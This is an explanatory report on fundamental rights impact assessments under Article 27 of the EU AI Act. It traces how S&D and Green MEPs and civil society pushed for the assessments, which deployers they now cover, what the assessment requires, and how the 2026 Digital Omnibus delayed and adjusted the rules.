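# Fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act, and the S&D and Greens campaign for them

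## How the demand for rights assessments entered the bill

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest rules concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or the safety component of one, or if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, public benefits, credit scoring, policing and migration.

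The rules apply to two main kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A bank that scores loan applicants with bought software is a deployer, and so is a welfare office that uses an AI system. The first draft of the law called deployers "users", and most papers from 2021 and 2022 do the same.

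Under Article 27, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify whom the system will affect and how it could harm those people's rights, for instance to privacy or equal treatment, and plan what to do if it does. The duty starts on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include it. Members of the European Parliament added it. This history mostly concerns two of the Parliament's groups, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the Greens/European Free Alliance (the Greens).

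Only the Commission can propose a law like this one. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then each agree on their own version, and the law passes if both accept a single text. They usually negotiate that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Inside Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on a bill, and the other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to follow it. Two committees shared the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member, for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew, for the civil liberties committee. Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky were the Greens' shadow rapporteurs in those committees.

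### Why the first draft left deployers almost alone

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a toy or a lift meets the technical requirements and then sells it. The legal scholar Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that the Act is still primarily product safety regulation, and that this is why it gives limited attention to fundamental rights. This model places nearly all the work on the provider, which for most Annex III uses would even check its own compliance. Under the proposal, users had to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data and monitor the system, but they did not have to assess how it might affect anyone's rights.

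Critics thought this put the question to the wrong party. The fullest version of their case is in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote with eight other organisations. They argued that a provider can test whether a system is accurate and secure, but cannot know who will use it on whom, or what will happen to the people it flags. The same software can be harmless in one office and ruinous in another, and only the organisation using it can see the difference beforehand. The coalition also had a political worry, that if the law assumed providers could fix every problem, large technology firms would end up setting the terms on which public services run, whether or not they had the expertise or any interest in protecting people's rights.

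When Parliament passed the final law in March 2024, van Sparrentak cited the Dutch child benefits scandal. Thanks to the AI Act, van Sparrentak said in a statement from Greens/EFA (2024), people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer". The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back, often all of it, over small errors in their paperwork. Many families fell deep into debt. From 2013 the authority had used a risk model to select applications for checking, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

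The case is a good but imperfect argument for a deployer's duty. Much of the damage came from what officials did after the model produced a score, above all the all-or-nothing repayment demands, and no technical check on the software would have caught that. Someone asking in advance which groups the system would affect, and how a false alarm would harm them, might have caught it. But the tax authority was running its own model. Under the Act it would have been both provider and deployer, so the scandal does not really show a supplier failing to foresee what a customer would do.

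Companies had already carried out human rights impact assessments for years, on mines for example. Mantelero traces the FRIA to that practice and to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires when the processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk. Organisations that had to do a DPIA could object to doing a second assessment. The coalition answered that data protection law covers only personal data, and proposed that organisations subject to both duties do the two assessments together.

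A harder problem is that the deployer assesses its own use of the system. An employer that has already paid for screening software has little reason to find fault with it. The coalition wanted to counter this by giving outside bodies time to comment and letting the public read the result. The assessment's value therefore depends heavily on the rules for consultation and publication, on which the S&D and Green texts later differed.

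### Two early resolutions

Parliament had asked for something similar before the Commission's proposal existed. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI, with Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish S&D member, as rapporteur and Lagodinsky as one of the shadow rapporteurs. The committee's version, which the European Parliament (2020) published that month, included a complete draft regulation. According to recital 40 of that draft, public authorities should assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying high-risk technology to support decisions with a direct and significant effect on citizens. This was a modest beginning, because a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself.

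The same committee went further on redress, saying that any person or company should be able to seek it for a decision that an AI system had made to their detriment and in breach of the law. It wanted member states to guarantee impartial human review of claims against both private firms and public bodies. It also wanted to keep the cost burden on companies, especially small ones, as low as possible by relying on existing tools, and named the DPIA rules as one.

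The second resolution, on AI in policing and the courts, followed on 6 October 2021, six months after the Commission had published its proposal. Its rapporteur was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian S&D member. In paragraph 20 the European Parliament (2021) explicitly called for a "compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment" before the deployment of any AI system for law enforcement or the judiciary. Civil society was to take an active part, and authorities were, as far as possible, to publish the assessments before deploying the systems. Members also asked for easily available complaint procedures, including access to a court, and for the authorities to tell people when they are subject to AI.

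The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021). It is a poor measure of support for assessments because the dispute was about surveillance. The day before, Parliament had rejected amendments from some members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), its largest group, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence*. Among other things, these members wanted to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance.

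Both the assessment and redress had been proposed by the end of 2021. But the assessments in these resolutions were for public authorities, the police and the courts, and neither text would have required a private bank or employer to examine its own use of AI.

### What civil society wrote and what the rapporteurs left out

That wider demand came from outside Parliament. In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a joint statement with nine recommendations for the bill. The coalition around EDRi then turned the ideas into legal wording that members could table unchanged.

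Under its model article, every user of an Annex III system would assess the system in the setting where it was to run. The user would set out the system's purpose, its area and period of use, its legality, its likely effect on fundamental rights, any particular risk to marginalised people, its effect on the environment and the steps that would reduce the harm. If no adequate steps existed, the user could not use the system. Authorities and interested bodies would have six weeks to comment, and the user would publish the results in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. Further articles would have given affected people the right to an explanation on request, to complain and to receive compensation. Public interest organisations could have complained without a victim's request.

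The coalition could point to a precedent in the Netherlands, where the interior ministry had already developed a human rights assessment for algorithms and members of parliament had backed a motion to make such assessments mandatory.

The two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, released their draft report on 20 April 2022. Campaigners gave it a mixed review in Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. The draft included a right to complain to a national authority and to seek a remedy. It required users of high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them, and public authorities to register the systems they use. It did not include the impact assessment, which the campaigners called "crucial". It also lacked a right to an explanation of an individual decision and a way for public interest groups to trigger an investigation.

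It is not obvious why a rapporteur from the S&D omitted the assessment, which his group soon made a priority. He may have done so only because a joint draft contains what both authors will sign. The draft left the assessment to the amendment stage, where any member could propose it.

### The S&D and Green amendments compared

Members tabled some 3,000 amendments. The two committees debated them on 30 June 2022, and much of the discussion concerned the protection of fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Benifei told colleagues that the assessment was "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". His own draft had also omitted it. Agence Europe reported that several other groups, which it did not name, shared the S&D position.

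The Greens and the S&D both tabled amendments that follow the civil society model closely, in places word for word, though each departs from it at different points. Both texts are on Parltrack, a site that archives Parliament's files by member. The Green version is amendment 1671, in *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The S&D version is amendment 2079, in *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese member of the group, probably did not table it alone. The amendments to the bill's preamble that open *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, the list for a German S&D colleague, are the same as hers and have the same numbers, so S&D members were evidently signing together.

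| | Civil society model | S&D (amendment 2079) | Greens (amendment 1671) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Users | Users | Providers, and deployers at each deployment |
| Who has a say | Authorities, equality and consumer bodies, unions and employers, data protection agencies, groups speaking for people at particular risk; six weeks to respond | Much the same bodies, plus representatives of the people affected; six weeks to respond | Groups at heightened risk, civil society, unions and employers; no fixed period |
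| Who publishes | Every user that goes ahead | Public authorities only | Every deployer |
| When to repeat it | At each new deployment | At each new use | At each new deployment, and regularly during use |
| Link to the DPIA | Done together, published as an addendum | No provision | Done together, published as an addendum |

The difference over publication matters most. Under the S&D text, a private bank or employer would have had to consult outsiders for six weeks, but could then have withheld the finished assessment from the public, including rejected job applicants. The Greens wanted every deployer to publish. They reinforced this with two further amendments, which would have required deployers to register each deployment of a high-risk system in the EU database and public authorities to register all their AI systems, whatever the risk.

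The S&D text had the firmer consultation requirement. It set a deadline and named the bodies to be consulted, whereas the Green text required deployers to "consult with relevant stakeholders", which they could have done with a few emails.

The Greens also divided the work differently from the S&D. Their article would have made providers assess the effects on rights too, and they placed it in the chapter on requirements for high-risk systems, next to the provider's risk management. The S&D placed its article among the duties of users and left providers out. Another Greens amendment would have required certified third parties to confirm that a system and its intended use complied with the law before a deployer used it. This would have directly addressed the problem of deployers assessing themselves, though it would have been expensive.

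Both groups kept the rule that an organisation could not use the system if it could not find a way to mitigate the risks. The S&D added that the organisation must then inform the provider and the national authorities.

S&D members also sought stronger individual rights. One amendment would have required every AI-based decision with legal or similarly significant effects to come with an explanation of the system's role, the main parameters and their relative weight, and the data about the person. This went beyond the civil society draft because nobody would have had to request the explanation. In March 2022, a month before the rapporteurs' draft appeared, S&D members in the legal affairs committee had proposed that authorities decide complaints within six months and that non-profit organisations be able to complain on their own initiative.

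It is harder to establish what opponents said about the assessment itself. In the June debate, Axel Voss, a German EPP member, argued over definitions and wanted the law to leave out certain static algorithms. Vitanov replied for the S&D that the law should cover "the widest possible area". Agence Europe's account includes no EPP objection to the assessment. Van Sparrentak later spoke of "an unprecedented Big Tech lobby" against the Act's rules, but she connected it especially with the largest AI models, so her remark is weak evidence of a fight over impact assessments.

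### From compromise to Parliament's position

On 11 January 2023, during the compromise talks, the rapporteurs discussed including an assessment for high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* mentions some of the proposed elements: geographical scope, specific risks for certain groups, environmental impact, and conformity with European and national law. All four had been in the civil society model and in both groups' amendments. Later that month, negotiators were also reworking the test for what counts as high-risk, and the reach of any assessment would depend on that test.

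The two committees adopted their joint text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The assessment was now Article 29a, placed among the duties of deployers, as the S&D had wanted. The article used the term "deployer", which the Greens had asked for throughout the bill.

The assessment did not stop the package from passing, but these votes were on the whole text, so they don't show how many members cared about the assessment. The S&D, the Greens, Renew and the Left held roughly 350 seats between them, so well over a hundred members from the EPP and further right, or from no group at all, voted for a text that contained it. Lagodinsky claimed the result for the Greens. "We have succeeded in adding multiple obligations", he said in Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory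 technologies* (2023), and the only one he named was the impact assessment.

The trilogue was due to open that evening. The governments had approved their own version in December 2022 without a rights assessment for deployers, so Parliament's negotiators would have to persuade them to accept one.

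## Which AI systems and which deployers are covered

Under the text agreed in the trilogue of June to December 2023, a deployer must carry out an assessment only if it belongs to one of the groups in Article 27 and the system is high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. A system that is high-risk only as a regulated product, such as AI in a surgical robot, does not trigger the duty, even in a public hospital.

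### The uses in Annex III

Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Software that plans a school's bus routes is used in education but is not on the list.

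Parliament's version of June 2023 added to the list AI meant to influence how people vote, the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, and software that watches students for cheating during tests. Negotiators removed the recommender systems in the trilogue and kept the other two. The S&D later counted the protection of democracy among its achievements.

Both Parliament and the governments wanted to add life and health insurance, but the governments' version exempted small firms that used AI for insurance or credit scoring. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, proposed giving up that exemption because the harm to people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company" (Council of the European Union, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 25 September 2023).

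Some uses are in Annex III because an attempt to ban them failed. The S&D and the Greens had backed a long list of bans in Parliament's text. The presidency accepted only some, and in a later note of 24 November, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), it suggested treating the rest as high-risk. These included emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, and facial recognition on recorded footage. A police force that uses such a system must therefore carry out an assessment, a much weaker restriction than the ban the two groups had wanted.

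### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with an Annex III use was high-risk. This rule was easy to apply, but it could cover trivial software, such as a program that removes duplicate job applications. The governments' version of December 2022 left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Under Parliament's text, an Annex III system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object.

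The compromise in the presidency's September note dropped the advance notification. Annex III systems would be high-risk unless the provider concluded otherwise by applying three criteria. A provider that did so would have to document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities could make random checks and order corrections. According to the Council note, Parliament's negotiators wanted to change the criteria to give providers more flexibility, so Parliament was not always the stricter side. The trilogue of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement, but by late November classification was no longer an open issue.

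The final Article 6(3) has four conditions. An Annex III system can escape the high-risk label if it does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that checks whether a teacher's marks deviate from the usual pattern is an example.
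- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the documents in a file.

The idea behind all four is that the system poses no significant risk because it does not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

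A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and must register the system in the EU's database. It must give the assessment to a national authority on request. The authority can overrule the provider and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

Letting providers decide whether their systems are exempt has practical advantages. They know what they have built, and an authority that had to approve every exemption in advance would need a lot of staff. Member states have been slow even to set up the authorities the Act already requires. But a provider gains by deciding that its system is exempt, because it then escapes most of the Act's requirements, and nobody has to check the decision before the system goes on sale. Parliament's legal service reportedly criticised the draft exemption in October 2023, partly for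 the legal uncertainty it would create.

The exemption matters for impact assessments because, in practice, the provider's decision that a system is exempt also determines whether the deployer assesses it. A welfare office that buys a tool described as "preparatory" will not assess it, although only the office knows how heavily its caseworkers rely on the tool's output. The coalition around EDRi had made the same objection to the 2021 proposal.

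The profiling rule narrows the exemption considerably, because nearly any tool that scores, ranks or flags individuals is profiling them and so cannot qualify. Software that handles documents about people without evaluating them can still qualify, and it too can do harm. A program that summarises a claimant's file might leave out a decisive fact, and its provider could still argue that summarising is preparatory work.

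The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined the problem in a December 2025 report, for which it interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland and other member states. It was concerned that the exemption could become a loophole and recommended reading it narrowly, since simple or preparatory tools can also affect people's rights. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the interviews took place, so the report is evidence of how the people interviewed understood the rules, not of how many providers will use the exemption.

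Guidelines could reduce disputes over which systems are high-risk. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that do and do not qualify. In July 2026 the EU's lawmakers were still citing late guidance as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

### How most private companies dropped out

Parliament's Article 29a would have applied to every deployer of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. A supermarket chain that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to assess the system's effect on their rights, as a ministry would.

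In a document of 10 July 2023, the Spanish presidency asked EU governments whether they could be flexible about such a duty, according to Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (November 2023) asked in a heading whether the assessment was "one of the heaviest responsibilities of deployers".

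The clearest evidence of who limited the assessment's coverage of the private sector is the presidency's note of 24 November, written twelve days before the final round of negotiations. The presidency told governments that accepting some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" to reach a deal with Parliament on the whole law. It proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". Only public bodies and private actors providing "services of general interest" would have to carry out the assessment. They could skip whatever a DPIA already covered and focus on risks the provider had not dealt with.

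The presidency proposed the cut on behalf of governments that had not wanted the duty at all, citing the burden on deployers. It did not name any government that had asked for the cut. The Council note also described the assessment as closely linked to the bans and to the exceptions for law enforcement, on which the governments had little room to compromise. This suggests that the presidency saw a light assessment as an offer it could make to Parliament in return for concessions on policing, though the note does not state this outright.

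The November offer did not cover banks and insurers, which were added at some point between then and the final text. Parliament's negotiators are the most likely source of the addition, since they had started from a duty on all deployers, but this is not established. In September, the presidency had already given up the small-firm exemption for the two uses at issue.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act therefore covers three groups:

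- bodies governed by public law, for any Annex III system outside critical infrastructure;
- private entities providing public services, on the same terms;
- any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

The boundary of the second group is uncertain. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act links public services to tasks in the public interest and lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital or a housing association can therefore expect to be covered. A private bus company is harder to place, because the list is open-ended but does not mention transport. In November 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, in an explanatory notice that accompanies its draft template. The guidance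 is provisional until the Commission finalises the notice, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027.

There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on public bodies, since people cannot take a benefits claim to a competing office and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities more directly than companies. But the negotiators did not follow that principle consistently, because they also included banks and insurers, and it is hard to see why being refused a loan should matter more than being refused a job. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, called the duty a step forward but criticised its "limited scope" in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

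In *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, issued after the December deal, the S&D Group claimed a crucial role in introducing the assessments and said that "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to carry them out. That is true of banks, insurers and firms that provide public services, but not of most companies. The statement omits that the duty falls mainly on public authorities and that ordinary private employers are exempt.

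The lawyers were still finishing the text, and the governments' press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), was no more precise. It referred to an obligation for "deployers of high-risk AI systems" in general. A more accurate account was already available in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by ECNL, a civil society organisation that had campaigned for the duty. It cited media reports that the duty would apply to all public deployers but only some private ones.

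### Four deployers

The table applies both tests to a typical system in each of four organisations.

| Deployer and system | High-risk? | Deployer covered? | Assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office that scores claimants' eligibility | Yes, public benefits | Yes, public body | Yes |
| Bank that scores people applying for loans | Yes, credit scoring | Yes, because of the use | Yes |
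| Private recruiter that ranks candidates | Yes, employment | No | No |
| Water utility whose AI is a safety component of the supply network | Yes, critical infrastructure | No, Article 27 excludes this area | No |

The same deployer may have to assess one system but not another. If the benefits office buys a program that only sorts incoming post by type of form, the provider can probably use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, in which case the office does not have to do an assessment. The credit scoring entry does not cover the bank's fraud detection software, because it expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. If the bank uses AI to rank job applicants, that system is high-risk, but the bank does not have to assess it because it is acting as an ordinary private employer.

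The recruiter's candidates are the clearest losers from the trilogue. The recruiter's software ranks people, which is profiling, so its provider cannot claim the exemption and the system must meet the Act's technical requirements. The recruiter has other duties as a deployer, such as monitoring the system, but it does not have to assess who might be harmed by the rankings and how. A city council that used the same software to rank applicants for its own jobs would have to make that assessment.

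The exclusion applies to the water utility whether a city or a private company owns it. Parliament's text already contained the exclusion, presumably because the main danger from such systems is physical. It covers only infrastructure systems, so a utility that is a public body must still do an assessment if it screens job applicants with AI. A privately owned utility must do one only if supplying water counts as a public service under Article 27. It plainly is one in ordinary speech, but recital 96 does not include water among its examples.

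### What changed in 2026

The duty was to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Product-based systems have until 2 August 2028.

The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. This is a much better reason for delaying the providers' duties than the deployers', since a benefits office does not need a technical standard to work out whom its system might harm. Article 27 was delayed because it is in the same part of the Act as the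 providers' obligations. The lawmakers also pointed to the late arrival of national authorities, which is more relevant because deployers must notify an authority of their results.

The delay also extends an exemption for existing systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act already had a rule like this, but the cut-off was August 2026. Moving the cut-off 16 months later extends the exemption to systems that providers launch in the meantime, and for private deployers the exemption has no end date.

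The exemption for systems already on the market also covers later copies. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. On a plain reading, a bank that starts using a scoring product in 2029 would not have to carry out an assessment if the provider first sold the product in November 2027 and never significantly changed it. The recital is mainly about providers, so a regulator might argue that a bank's first use should be treated separately, but the wording of Article 111 favours the bank.

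Public authorities get a grace period, but providers and deployers of systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. A benefits office that has been scoring claimants since 2025 could therefore wait until then. The deadline does not clearly help patients of a private hospital, because it applies to systems intended for "public authorities", a narrower term than the one in Article 27.

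In 2023 Parliament wanted only a one-year wait before the law applied, because it feared that many high-risk systems would enter the market first, Kluwer Competition Law Blog reported. The Council and the private sector wanted two years. After the Omnibus, the wait for Annex III systems is three years and four months.

The Omnibus also shortened the public database entry for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission had proposed abolishing the entry in November 2025. Parliament and the Council kept it but deleted the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, so someone searching the database can see that a company calls its welfare software "preparatory", but not why, or whether the software is on sale in their country. Authorities can still demand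 the full assessment. Entries for systems used in policing and migration are in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

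## What the assessment requires and what is done with it

Suppose a benefits office buys AI software that scores every claim, and its staff investigate the highest-scoring claims for error or fraud. Article 27(1) of the EU AI Act requires the office to complete an assessment in six parts, lettered (a) to (f), before it first uses the software. This imaginary office is similar enough to the Dutch tax authority to show what problems each part might reveal.

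### The six parts

Under point (a), the office describes the process in which it will use the software, in line with the purpose the provider intended. Much of the harm may come from this process rather than the software. A person flagged by mistake could lose their home if the office stops their payments at once, whereas continuing to pay them during the check would limit the harm to lost time and worry.

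Under point (b), the office must state how long and how often it will use the system. If the system scores every claim monthly for three years, it could repeatedly flag the same unusual but honest claimant.

Under point (c), the office names the categories of people and groups likely to be affected. Listing only "claimants" would be correct but almost useless. A better answer would include the partners and children who live on the same payment, and people whose records the software may treat as unusual, such as seasonal workers with irregular incomes.

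Point (d) covers the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system. If the software flags 2,000 of 100,000 claims and 500 of those contain a real error, the other 1,500 claimants go through a needless check. That may still be better than picking claims at random, but the office needs to know who the 1,500 are. If most of them are seasonal workers or migrants, the office may have a discrimination problem.

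To find out, the office might need sensitive data, such as claimants' ethnic origin. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council allowed deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but did not oblige anyone to look for bias.

For point (e), the office describes how people will oversee the system in line with the provider's instructions. It should explain who reviews a flagged claim, what that person can see and whether they can dismiss the flag. An official who has to clear eighty flags in a day, and is not told why the claims were flagged, will probably not dismiss many.

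The Omnibus softened the rule on staff training. Deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, warns that this could lower the quality of the assessments.

Finally, point (f) requires the office to describe what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The office might promise to restore wrongly stopped payments within a week and give a named manager the power to switch the software off.

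The office does not have to show that it needs the software, or that the benefits justify the harm. Apart from human oversight, it does not have to plan how to make the harm less likely. It could predict that the software would wrongly cut off hundreds of families, describe a good process for handling complaints, and start using the software the next day. Article 27 would not prohibit this, though data protection or discrimination law might.

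### What remained of Parliament's version

Parliament's Article 29a would have required more of the office before it could start.

| | Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Verify that the use complies with fundamental rights law | No equivalent |
| Environment | Assess foreseeable harm | No equivalent |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan to reduce the harms identified | Measures for when the risks materialise |
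| If there is no adequate plan | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the authority | No equivalent |
| Consultation | Involve affected groups' representatives and public bodies as far as possible; six weeks to respond; small and medium-sized firms exempt | Optional, in recital 96 |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and the largest digital platforms | Summary from public authorities, with exceptions |
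| If circumstances change | New assessment | Update of the existing one |

The final Act kept some form of the requirements to describe the use, the affected groups, the risks to them, human oversight and complaint handling. Consultation moved to a recital, under which deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The office may therefore consult a claimants' association, as it could without the Act, but does not have to.

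The most serious loss was the rule against using a system without a plan to mitigate its risks. Both the S&D and the Greens had included this rule in their amendments. It would not have been a strong barrier, because each office would have written its own plan, and one determined to go ahead would have found its plan adequate. But an authority could then have examined the plan and called it a sham. Under the final text, an office can comply with the law by honestly predicting serious harm.

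The cuts fit the light duty that the Spanish presidency had proposed in November 2023.

### From the office to the authority

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already done. Reusing its own assessment makes sense for an agency with twenty branches that all use the software the same way. Relying on the provider's is harder to defend, since campaigners wanted deployers to do assessments because a provider cannot know how each customer will use its product.

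The office itself decides whether any of the six parts is out of date, and if one is, it must update the information. A change of policy, such as stopping payments during checks, should lead to an update even if the software has not changed.

The office must then send the results and the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The office can start using the system without the authority's approval or a reply. Deployers may be exempt from notifying the authority if a system was allowed onto the market early under Article 46, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

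Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work, which could include the office's assessment. Since the Omnibus, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the deployer if necessary. EDRi objected that this extra step could delay access and weaken independent oversight. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask deployers directly.

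The public sees much less of the assessment. Except in critical infrastructure, public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. Banks, insurers and private hospitals have no such duty. Police and migration authorities register in the closed part of the database and do not have to supply the summary, even though a mistake by their systems can deprive someone of their liberty.

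### The missing fine

An office that skips the assessment may never pay a fine. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system, but not the duty to carry out the assessment, which is in Article 27.

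The assessment is still mandatory. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective penalties for any infringement of the Act, but each country can decide how severe they are, and they can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Each country also decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies, the main group that Article 27 covers.

A regulator may be able to fine a public authority indirectly for not doing the assessment. Article 26 requires public authorities to register, and registration includes a summary of the assessment. An authority that has not done one cannot properly complete its entry, so a regulator might pursue the missing summary under Article 26. No regulator has tested this, and it would not work against a bank, which does not have to register.

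The omission might have been an oversight in 2024, but it is harder to explain as one after the Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council added a different item to the list in Article 99(4) and still left out Article 27. They also let the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, fine the operators it supervises for breaching any provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", so they knew the list had gaps. However, the AI Office supervises only certain systems, and only deployers that are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. National authorities still supervise a benefits office that uses bought software.

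### Doing it alongside a data protection assessment

A benefits office that scores its claimants will almost certainly also have to do a data protection impact assessment. Like the fundamental rights assessment, it describes the planned use and examines risks to people's rights and freedoms, but it covers only risks that come from processing personal data.

EDRi and its co-signatories accept that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but they argue that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security. They also point to harms that come from automation itself, a system's design or other kinds of data rather than from personal data. A FRIA should cover issues such as access to services, imbalances of power and whether people can challenge the outcome. For the benefits office, a DPIA might establish that it stores claimants' records securely and lawfully, while the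 FRIA should examine what happens to a family whose payments stop.

In other respects the DPIA is stricter. The organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out measures to address the risks. Where appropriate, it must seek the views of the people affected. If a high risk would remain despite its measures, it must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. Parliament failed to get several similar rules into Article 27.

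Under the original Article 27(4), a FRIA had to "complement" an existing DPIA, which left it unclear whether the deployer had to repeat what the DPIA already covered. The 2026 amendment settled this by allowing the deployer to refer to the relevant section of the DPIA, or copy it into the FRIA, where the DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27. Article 27(5) now requires the official template to allow for both options.

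This is formally a modest change, because the deployer still has to cover all six parts. EDRi worries that deployers will assert that their DPIA covers everything and do little or no further work. Cross-references also create a practical problem, because the market surveillance authority receives the completed template but not necessarily the DPIA, and may have to request the DPIA to understand the template. Deployers can avoid this by copying the relevant DPIA passage into the template.

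The politics of the amendment are less clear than those of 2023. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and they reached a deal on 7 May. EDRi welcomed the survival of FRIAs and reported that industry had pressed for their removal or replacement, but it did not name the companies or politicians involved. It is not established who proposed the cross-references or what the S&D and the Greens did about them, so this evidence does not show that either group saved the assessment.

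### The draft template

Article 27 does not specify how much detail an answer needs, so a lot depends on the template. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked for a public consultation on the template (ENNHRI, 2025). The Commission opened one on 16 November 2026.

The AI Office wrote the draft questionnaire with input from the FRA, the EU's rights agency. According to the European Commission, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and has an explanatory notice on matters such as when to do the assessment and how it relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

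The Commission is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and gave them until 4 December to volunteer. These trials may be more useful than the written comments, because a question that seems clear to a lawyer in Brussels may get a one-word answer from overworked staff at a benefits office. A trial would expose such problems while the wording can still change.

Good questions in the template could lead the office to list more than just "claimants" as the people affected. But a template that follows Article 27(1) cannot restore the duties Parliament sought and didn't get. It could include a question about whether the office consulted anyone, but it could not require the office to consult.

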